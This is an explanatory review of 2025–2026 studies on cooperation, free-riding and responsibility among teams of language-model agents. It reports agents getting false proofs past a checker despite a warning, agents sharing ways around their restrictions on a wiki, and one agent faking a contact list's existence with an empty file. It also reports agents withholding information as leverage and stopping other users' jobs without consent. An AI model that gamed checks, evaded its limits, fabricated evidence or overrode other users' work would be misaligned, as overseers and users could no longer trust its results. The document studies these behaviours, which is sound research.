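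The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every accepted proof. They also had a channel for sending bug reports and grievances to the organisers. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the prompt required genuine proofs and included a warning that any attempt to get around the checks would earn zero credit. The first accepted proof of a problem closed that problem to all other agents.

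In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to get false proofs accepted, and other agents learned of it from the library and private messages. Within another 27 minutes, the agents had gotten proofs accepted for the remaining 34 problems. Nine agents cheated readily, five cheated after first holding back, and 62 never noticed what was happening.

The other 24 agents audited proofs, warned their peers or complained, although nobody had assigned them to. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes one agent that examined the library after losing a difficult problem. It alerted other agents privately, filed formal bug reports and stopped work until the organisers restored the system's integrity. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others demanded that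 the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical repairs to the checker.

None of this stopped the cheating. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted by tbreak, called the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". The organisers were not watching the complaints channel during the run, and the researchers read the messages only afterwards. The agents could not remove a false proof from the library, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty, and more volunteers would have faced the same limits.

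Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 (63%) opposed it. Such a high share is hard to explain with the free-rider model. As far as the agents knew, one clear report would alert the organisers, so their situation was close to a volunteer's dilemma. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium of that game, 63% of 38 agents would volunteer only if the burden of volunteering were almost zero compared with the benefit.

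The agents may indeed have given up very little to warn others. As false proofs closed one problem after another, honest agents had less work to set aside. The agent that wrote the public warning Clark quotes believed by then that no problems were left. Some agents also had something to gain, since honest competitors would get another chance if the organisers cancelled the false proofs and reopened the problems. An agent that warns others while it still has plenty of its own work to do would be better evidence of helpfulness.

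"Unasked" also needs qualification. The researchers appointed no monitors, but they told the agents to collaborate, forbade cheating and provided a place to report problems. An agent that takes such a prompt seriously might see reporting as part of its job. Coding agents told only to close tickets would have much less encouragement to report problems.

The run suggests that copies of a model will not all act alike. Among agents with the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), some cheated, some protested and others carried on unaware, perhaps because they had different personas or had seen different messages. Such variety makes a large group more likely to contain a volunteer, but also a cheat. Competition also turned five honest agents into cheats, one of which saw false proofs go unpunished and decided that the threatened penalty was a bluff.

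The Next Web and tbreak both report that the pattern recurred in independent runs, but this is a case study of one model. It can't show what caused the whistleblowing, because the researchers did not compare these runs with, for example, runs where the prompt didn't mention cheating or runs where complaining used up scarce time.

### Help outside the experiment, and help when time is short

Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appear to warn each other unasked. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, using lists of keywords to identify instructions and warnings. About 18% of the posts contained language that might prompt another agent to act. These posts drew a higher proportion of cautionary replies than other posts, and hostile replies were rare.

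Even so, most comments were neutral, and agreement was more common than caution. There were so few comments that at least 85% of the posts in the data had no reply. The keywords were also crude, since "use" or "should" was enough to mark a post as an instruction. People may also have written some of the warnings. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that early reporting implied weak or absent checks on whether an agent or a person ran each account.

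Agents may also help each other against their operator's interests. Clark describes how, in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions, which let them skip research that their task required. So a model that readily helps other agents may still not do the support work its operator needs.

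How much help agents give may depend mostly on how much time they have. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found with one model that agents with separate tasks did each other favours on 86% of tasks when the helper had 15 turns, 43% when it had eight and none when it had four. When instructions told the helper to help, it did so on 87% of tasks even with four turns. Four turns were evidently enough for both jobs, so the agents had stopped helping because they put their own tasks first.

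That pattern fits neither a pure free-rider, which would not have helped at 15 turns either, nor an agent that always helps. If the ten agents in the repository behave similarly, they may answer questions and check each other's code in a quiet week, then stop when tickets pile up. More changes would then go in with less review, so the agents would be most likely to miss faults when they were producing the most code.

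## The view that missing roles are a fault of system design

On a third view, agents' motives rarely matter, because a single organisation runs most deployed systems and a designer there decides who does what. In Carlini's compiler project, one agent wrote documentation because Carlini gave it that job, and it made no difference whether the other 15 would have written any unasked.

If the ten agents in the repository have no working reviewer, the operator has probably made a mistake. The operator may have left review out of the instructions, or divided the work in a way that hid the need for review, because no agent was assigned to run the whole program. Or the operator may have appointed a reviewer that can't run the whole program or block a bad change.

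Reid and colleagues give an invented example in guidance that Australia's industry department commissioned but has not adopted as policy. A chatbot asks a booking agent to arrange a contractor's trip to Sydney. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the blank field for the departure airport makes the agent stop and ask. Asking for missing details is a small support task, and the form prompts the agent to do it without changing either agent's payoff.

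### What goes wrong in multi-agent runs

Much of the evidence for this view comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies failures in seven popular frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents) with the help of six expert annotators. The latest version covers 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did) and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups. System design accounts for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%. "Misalignment" here means poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification.

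An earlier version used a little over 200 traces. Its figures were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces. The much larger sample barely changed the share for verification.

The name of the largest group makes the case for the design view look stronger than it is. The group includes agents disobeying the task's explicit instructions, which makes up 11.8% of all failures and isn't evidence that the designer left something out. The verification group includes missing or incomplete checks (8.2% of all failures), stopping too early (6.2%), and incorrect checks, in which an agent approves faulty work (9.1%). Appointing a checker would help with the missing checks, but the incorrect ones occurred in teams that already had an agent checking.

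The models that produced these traces, from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, are now well out of date. Later work using the same categories suggests that verification is still a weak point. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash verified incorrectly in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that difference follows by definition, because an agent has more chances to approve a wrong answer in a run that ends in one.

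*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) let agents consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, verification failures remained common in every version of the system, and agents often ignored what other agents told them. Adding an adviser to a system does not provide support if the agents ignore its advice.

### The AI organisations study

A more direct test compares a team with a single agent running on the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and the MATS research programme, ran this comparison on 12 simulated tasks. They defined an AI organisation as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

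Ten of the tasks were requests to a business consultancy, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had punished, such as discriminatory lending. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks were the software tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues later adapted: the sepsis program, and a news recommender that can win more views by promoting misinformation. In the software teams, a project manager divided the work and the coders approved one another's contributions.

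Language models graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, defined as closeness to the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The software tasks didn't need model graders because the researchers could run the programs and count the missed sepsis cases or false articles.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than lone agents on business goals but lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Lone agents refused more often, and refusals earned top marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that did what the client asked. Human raters who did not know the origin of the proposals also rated teams lower, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1 on a sample of 74, compared with 0.72 for lone agents.

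In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from lending and pointed out that poorer customers paid more in fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested products that would help customers build credit. A team of agents proposed using postcodes to find customers in low-income areas. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a step to the plan to prepare paperwork that would defend the bank against regulators.

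Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to how teams divided the work. Agents with broad roles pointed out ethical problems, but specialists that searched the web or made financial projections did their part without considering them. The specialists ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. An agent working alone handled the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

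The software teams made similar errors. In one run, an agent wrote in the documentation that the recommender would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88% of the team's top 50, compared with 20% for a lone agent. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to sacrifice accuracy for views, and comparing the documentation with the code would have exposed it. In a different run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment.

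According to Infobae, Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business School told CNBC that the problems of agent teams are mostly management problems. However, Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. That seems to be a problem for the design view, but the variations mostly concerned who did which specialist job and who could email whom. The study did not test whether making one agent responsible for the ethics of the whole proposal would help.

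Changing the model made a large difference on some tasks. The table shows the average team score minus the average lone-agent score, with scores ranging from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

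With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly vanished on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, and so did the teams' business advantage. On the recommender task, Opus 4.5 made lone agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. A design fault can't be the whole cause if changing the model nearly closes the gap on some tasks while the roles stay the same. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

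### Giving one agent authority over the result

The improvement with Opus 4.5 did not carry over to later models. In the sepsis experiment of Srinivasan and colleagues, the teams' shortfall in cases caught was about 5 percentage points with the older Opus 4.1, but 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and more with Mythos Preview. Shen and colleagues organised their teams differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect better models to solve the problem.

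Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which they define by behaviour: an agent that steps in to stop a harm when working alone does not do so when working with others. Detecting it therefore requires a comparison with a lone agent, but no judgement about who is to blame. Some theorists use the term differently, for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. The model had to support each positive label with a quotation.

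In their standard team, the project manager gave each of the eight coders one part of the program. The coders could not message one another, and nobody had the job of making sure that the assembled program was safe. The researchers then tried changes to this arrangement:

- a group chat for the whole team
- reviewers, who were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, with or without instructions to check safety
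- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do
- a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work
- a safety lead, one of the eight coders, who answered for the safety of the finished program and could edit any file

Review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Reporting to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them, did not reliably close it either. The table gives the average gain in score over the standard team across five Claude models, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the share of the top 50 articles that were not misinformation.

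| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Document and lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Lone agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, appointing a safety lead was enough for the team to match a lone agent on average, though the effect varied across models. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible and should fix safety problems wherever they originated did not close the gap. The standard team therefore lacked more than permission to act. Naming one agent also made clear who should act, as it does in the volunteer's dilemma.

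On the recommender, the lead alone achieved almost nothing, and even with the document the team closed only about two-thirds of the gap. The harm may have been harder to notice there, and authority to fix a fault helps little if the agent hasn't seen it. Some agent observed the harm in about 7% of the standard team's recommender runs, compared with 27% of its sepsis runs.

The document seems to work differently from the lead. Testing, discovery and attempted repair statistically account for 76% of the lead's gain on the sepsis task but only 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. They assigned the arrangements at random, so there is good evidence that the lead and the document caused the gains. The evidence for how they did so is weaker, because the researchers observed the testing and repairs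 without controlling them.

They also tried a version of the remedy in the consultancy, in which an ethics lead stood outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this alone raised the proposals' ethics score above that of a single agent.

However, a program could catch every case by treating everyone, and treating a patient cost $4,000, compared with $500 for discharging one. With Mythos Preview, adding the lead raised the share of cases caught by 79 points, while a lone agent was 60 points above the standard team. The lead therefore shifted the balance further towards safety than a lone agent did, presumably at greater expense. That may be right for sepsis, but in a repository, an agent responsible only for safety could easily demand more checking than the work is worth.

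### Work that nobody owns

Official guidance includes similar remedies. For systems under one organisation, Reid and colleagues recommend specifying each agent's role for each task, checking the final output against the user's original request, and naming a person who is accountable for each agent's behaviour.

They illustrate the danger with an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI Digest lets agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, and each lost more than eight hours.

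No agent was responsible for checking where a shared file came from. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling files with their creator and the evidence behind them, which would have made the empty file easier to recognise. But the agents kept looking for the list even though people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. The missing check helps to explain how the error spread, but not why the agents persisted in it after being corrected.

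### Where the explanation falls short

The design view fits systems with one designer. When agents serve different owners, each owner can write roles only for its own agents, and the owners must agree before they can share a reviewer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between such agents with the types that Cemri and colleagues found in teams that share a workspace. Some, such as failing to re-check a result or detecting a fault without acting on it, occur in both settings. Others arise only because the agents have separate owners or private information. The same act can be loyal service to one owner and a failure for another, a conflict that better role descriptions can't resolve.

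Even under one owner, an agent may neglect the job it has. The coders in the AI organisations study had to approve one another's work, but they tended to just run existing tests and approve it. Infobae describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents knew which member was the expert but still averaged the expert's opinion with everyone else's. The problem was worse in larger teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* argues that some failures would persist even with perfectly specified roles and robust checkers. Joint training can also leave some learning agents idle, whatever role the designer intended for them.

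A designer also has to know which role is missing. Srinivasan and colleagues appointed a safety lead after earlier experiments had shown that teams neglected safety on the same tasks. The operator of a new system may not know whether the neglected work will be security, documentation or something nobody has thought of. Making every agent responsible for everything may not help, since a similar instruction about safety alone did not work in the sepsis experiment. For work nobody foresaw, a team may still depend on agents that help without being asked.

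The design view also risks treating every failure as a design fault. The operator of the ten-agent repository chose to score agents on closed tickets, so even pure free-riding there is in some sense the operator's doing. To be a distinct explanation, the design view has to predict that assigning a role, with the information and authority it needs, will get the work done even if payoffs stay the same. The sepsis result supports this prediction, because the safety lead succeeded without any special reward. But all the agents on that team had the same goals, and the lead gave up nothing by testing the program. A harder test would use a reviewer that closes three fewer tickets for every round of review it does.

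## Do language-model agents put their own outcomes first?

An agent that reviews code instead of closing tickets makes a sacrifice only if it prefers to close more tickets. "Prefer" can mean several things for a language model, and evidence that a model has a preference in one sense may be only weak evidence that it has one in another.

An agent's "outcome" can mean the reward its developer used in training. A model rewarded for finishing its own tasks may have learned to put them ahead of other agents' requests. Tokens awarded in an experiment were not part of that reward, so to study the effect of training, researchers need to compare versions of the model from before and after it.

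"Prefer" can also mean pursuing a payoff described in the prompt, such as the ticket count. An agent that does this may just be following instructions, and it might pursue the group's total if instructed differently.

Most experiments measure whether an agent behaves as if its own score mattered most, whatever the cause. But an agent can look selfish because it misread the rules or lost track of a request, or generous because it splits everything evenly by default.

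### When the prompt sets no goal

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which language models learned the rules of a public goods game but weren't told what to aim for. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.6.

Before contributing, each agent joined one of two groups with separate pots. In one group, members had 20 extra tokens to use for sanctions. Each token could either reward another agent with one token or punish it by taking away three. The other group had no sanctions. Agents could see what others had done in recent rounds, but the software reshuffled their labels each time, so nobody could build a reputation. They also couldn't send messages.

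Each agent would earn 40 tokens a round if every agent kept everything, and 52 if every agent contributed everything and nobody punished. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that gave five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
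| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

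Developers train reasoning models such as o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning can push models towards free-riding. The results for o1-mini fit this conclusion, since its contributions fell to zero over time. The o3-mini results fit less well, because its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed ten or so tokens, whatever the others did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

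Paying for sanctions is a monitoring role, and most of these models took it on without being told to. They favoured rewards, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target, and some groups punished far too much. Given what it contributed, o3-mini at high effort would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishments. It earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

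Llama explained one contribution by saying that it would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Each contribution actually lowers the giver's payoff, unless rewards offset the loss. An o1-mini agent reasoned, correctly, that keeping its tokens would earn it the most. Both agents were thinking about their own payoff, so the difference in their contributions doesn't show that Llama cared more about the group.

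Huynh and colleagues provide better evidence that contributing can be a habit. In their game, six agents start with 40 units each and can put zero, two or four into a pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, all agents keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. If each agent gives 20 units, each keeps 20. If they all give nothing, each keeps an average of 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore does better by giving nothing when p is below 50%, and by giving exactly 20 each when p is above 50%.

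Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which plan paid better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

Some behaviour that looked selfish was also a habit. Qwen3-235B gave two units in most rounds and almost always nothing in the last, which resembles the last-round defection that game theory predicts. But it stopped just as often when its contribution was still needed to reach the target as when it wasn't, and its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. At high risk, stopping lowered the agent's own expected payoff. Grok 4.20 made the opposite error and kept contributing after the pot had reached the target.

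### When the prompt asks for the group's total

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of ten agents, all running on the same model, over 20 rounds. The agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information. Each agent always had two open tasks, and each task needed four out of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could send any number of messages per turn, and a sender kept its own copy of whatever it sent.

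The best policy was simply to ask every holder for what was missing, send whatever others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they were ready. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average, which serves as the ceiling.

Low output could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at requesting it and submitting tasks. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, software asked every listed holder for each missing piece of information in every round, and the agents decided whether to reply. With automated replies, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

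The researchers also tried three remedies. The first was a protocol that spelled out the best policy. The second was a $1,000 bonus (10% of the revenue from a task) for each piece of information sent. The third was hiding other agents' revenues, in case seeing them made the agents competitive. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | No help | Automated requests | Automated replies | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Revenues hidden |
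|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

More capable models did not do consistently better. The correlation between output and a general ranking of the models was 0.16, although with eight models only a very strong relationship could have been distinguished from chance. For example, o3 did far worse than the smaller o3-mini.

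The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information. All three came close to the maximum when software replied for them, but stayed below 20% when software made requests for them.

### Unwilling or overloaded?

Other evidence supports this conclusion for o3. It answered about 60% of requests, whether or not software sent them. The researchers also searched the private notes that agents wrote each round. In 39% of o3's notes, they found talk of withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first. They found no such talk in the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not include trading.

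Even so, o3's behaviour served its own interests poorly. When all ten agents held out for a better deal, each completed about three tasks instead of 20. In another note, an agent planned to wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", even though senders kept a copy. At least some of the bargaining may therefore have come from misunderstanding the rules.

The evidence that o3-mini puts its own outcomes first is much weaker. It answered 95% of requests when working without help, so it was clearly willing to share. (An appendix gives 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs and doesn't explain the difference.) Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding. When software took over the requests, o3-mini still answered 77% of them, yet its output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%.

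A rough calculation suggests that unanswered requests can't account for this fall. Suppose an agent lacks all four pieces for a task, each request succeeds at random 77% of the time, and the software asks again every round. The agent would have all four pieces after about two rounds on average, instead of one. With another round to submit the task, each task would take about three rounds instead of two, so the group would still reach about two-thirds of the ceiling. To reduce output to 17%, the refusals would have had to block an unusually large number of tasks.

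The agents also finished less of their own work. o3-mini submitted 95% of the tasks for which it had all the information without automated requests, but only 61% with them. Submitting tasks was the only way to earn revenue, so a selfish agent would have done it first. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern. When software sent the requests, it answered 65% of them instead of 45%, but its output halved.

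Overload would explain both results. The software sent a request to every agent that held a missing piece, and more agents held each piece as information spread, so agents faced a long list of requests every round. Automated replies removed this work, so the near-perfect scores in that condition show what agents can do when they have no one else to help. The load was possible to handle, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% under the same conditions. But an agent that struggles with too many requests is different from one that refuses to help, and fewer or better-organised requests might solve its problem.

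In a separate test with 20 agents and no automation, o3-mini's output fell only slightly, from 50% of the ceiling to 47%. The researchers report a much steeper fall in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, but their figures for 20 agents match the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is a different measure. Adding agents did not by itself overwhelm o3-mini, so if overload is the explanation, the volume of automated requests probably caused it.

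The remedies give mixed support to the idea that agents were unwilling to share. The bonus gave even a selfish agent a reason to share, and it raised o3's output by 191%. But o3's response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the proportion of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%, so the bonus evidently did more than make o3 willing to reply. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol (99%) than from the bonus (75%), and o3-mini gained least from the bonus. If reluctance to share was their main problem, the bonus should have helped them most.

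Claude Sonnet 4 completed 5% fewer tasks with the bonus and 15% fewer when other agents' revenues were hidden, but its results varied so much between runs that both drops may be due to chance. The intervention that hid revenues also removed public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes, so other models' gains under it don't show that comparing revenues had made them competitive.

### When the prompt asks for the agent's own payoff

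Telling an agent to maximise its own payoff can change its behaviour far more than the size of that payoff does. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, this instruction cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 18.0 units to 0.3 when there was no risk of disaster. But at a 10% risk, it gave about 20 units with or without the instruction. With the instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

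Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar instruction in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, telling nine models to maximise their final payout in six one-off games. Each model read which actions it and the other agents had publicly announced, then privately chose what to do. On average, models departed from their announced action 56.6% of the time. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke.

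One of the games was a volunteer's dilemma. Volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. An agent that trusts the others' announcements earns the most by volunteering only when nobody else has promised to. This means breaking its own promise in exactly half of the cases. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did this in groups of three to five.

These two models volunteered whenever they had reason to think that nobody else would, so a high rate of broken promises does not by itself show neglect. In groups of three, Qwen3-235B always did what it had announced. When it had announced that it would not volunteer and nobody else had offered, it let everyone, including itself, take the $5 loss.

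Shi and colleagues classify dropping out as harmless to the group if another agent has promised to volunteer, but that is true only if the other agent keeps its promise. They tested one agent at a time and assumed that the others would keep their promises. If three copies of GPT-5-mini had all promised to volunteer, each would have relied on the other two, and none would have volunteered. In the ten-agent repository, several agents might say they will fix the build and then each leave it to the others.

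In the public goods game, breaking a promise always hurt the group. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B departed from their announcements about 83% of the time, the rate expected of an agent that breaks every promise to contribute any amount above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42–49% of the time, and the small Qwen3-30B never did. Across all six games, the models did not acknowledge breaking a promise in most of their written reasoning. This is more consistent with agents calculating the best payoff, as the prompt asked, than with agents setting out to deceive.

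### What post-training changes

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of training by comparing successive versions of seven small open-weight models. The base version has only learned to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and later train it further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version, prompted to maximise their long-run payoff, played repeated games for 200 rounds.

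In the volunteer's dilemma, fine-tuning made models volunteer much less. When volunteering meant giving up an eighth of the benefit it brought to each agent, base versions volunteered 81% of the time, compared with 52% after fine-tuning and 46% after further training. Across six games, showing models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two also lowered cooperation, by about 1 percentage point in base versions, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 after further training.

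Because one volunteer is enough, volunteering less can be good for a group, even if the change here looks like a shift towards self-interest. The table applies the measured rates to an imaginary group of five agents that decide independently and each gain 8 if anyone volunteers.

| Version | Volunteers when it costs 1 | Expected group total | Volunteers when it costs 7 | Expected group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
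| Base | 81% | 36.0 | 70% | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 52% | 36.4 | 42% | 22.6 |
| Further trained | 46% | 35.9 | 34% | 23.1 |

When volunteering takes little time, training makes almost no difference to the group, since the time saved on duplicated work offsets the greater risk that nobody volunteers. When it takes a lot of time, the trained versions do much better, because the base versions volunteer more than the group needs.

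That justification doesn't apply to the public goods game, because every contribution adds to the total. The trained versions contributed less there too, and their groups earned less on average. Part of the change may come from better understanding, since the trained versions also responded more to changes in the payoffs. If a base model barely reacts when volunteering costs seven times as much, its volunteering may reflect inattention to the payoffs more than generosity.

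The results also cast doubt on tests that ask for a single decision. In one-off versions of the volunteer's dilemma, the further-trained versions volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones. In repeated play, they volunteered about 7 points less often, and the comparison shifted in this direction for all seven models. An agent that offers to fix the build on the first day of a long project may not keep doing it, particularly if it can see how rarely the others have.

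### Populations of hundreds of agents

Users' choices can make a population selfish even if no model has a selfish disposition. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for repeated games and turn them into code. In half of the prompts, they asked for a strategy that put the agent first, using words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and in the other half they used words such as "prosocial". In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's prosocial strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%.

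The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an agent that followed one of these strategies. From time to time, users compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude that had earned more. The researchers ran this simulation for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a game about harvesting a shared resource.

When agents played in groups of 64, selfish attitudes spread to between 81% and 91% of the population, and the groups scored between 4% and 23% on a scale where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best. In groups of four, they scored between 57% and 91%, and between 18% and 56% of the population had group-minded attitudes. A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators by chance, and its success encourages others to copy them.

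Some of the damage in large groups comes from the rules of the public goods game. Because the pot is split, an agent gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. That decline wouldn't occur with a shared tool. The simulated strategies also couldn't negotiate or identify individual free-riders, which real agents might be able to do.

The simulation is still relevant where agents have different owners, because an owner who sees another's agent close more tickets by skipping review has a reason to copy its instructions. Huynh and colleagues found a related effect when they simulated selection among whole models. When selection acted within a single group of six, the model that contributed least relative to its partners did best, and groups reached the target less often as a result. In a larger population that mixed at random, selection favoured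 a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

### Agents that serve different users

Token games leave out most of what agents do at work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested more realistic tasks with the newest models in any of these experiments, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each agent served one user, and the users' requests competed for a shared resource. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served all the users.

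One task closely resembles the ten-agent repository. Four users each wanted a faulty code change fixed and merged before a release, but their agents shared one or two test machines and didn't have time to finish all four changes. With Opus 5, the team merged changes worth 81% of the value of the best possible plan, and the coordinator reached 92%. Sonnet 5's results were similar.

The agents seldom merged the most valuable changes first. Opus 5's agents apparently did so because they lacked information about what mattered most, rather than because each put its own user's change ahead of the rest. When the researchers told them the release manager's order of priority, the team did about as well as one with an added leader, which reached 97%. Sonnet 5's agents also needed an instruction to drop the lowest-priority change.

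In another task, four to 16 agents, each working for its own researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this inactivity, even though it resembles the volunteer's dilemma, because an agent that never acts also fails its own user.

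The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because someone was cutting the less important jobs. Opus 5's restraint was fairer to individual users but may have left this work undone.

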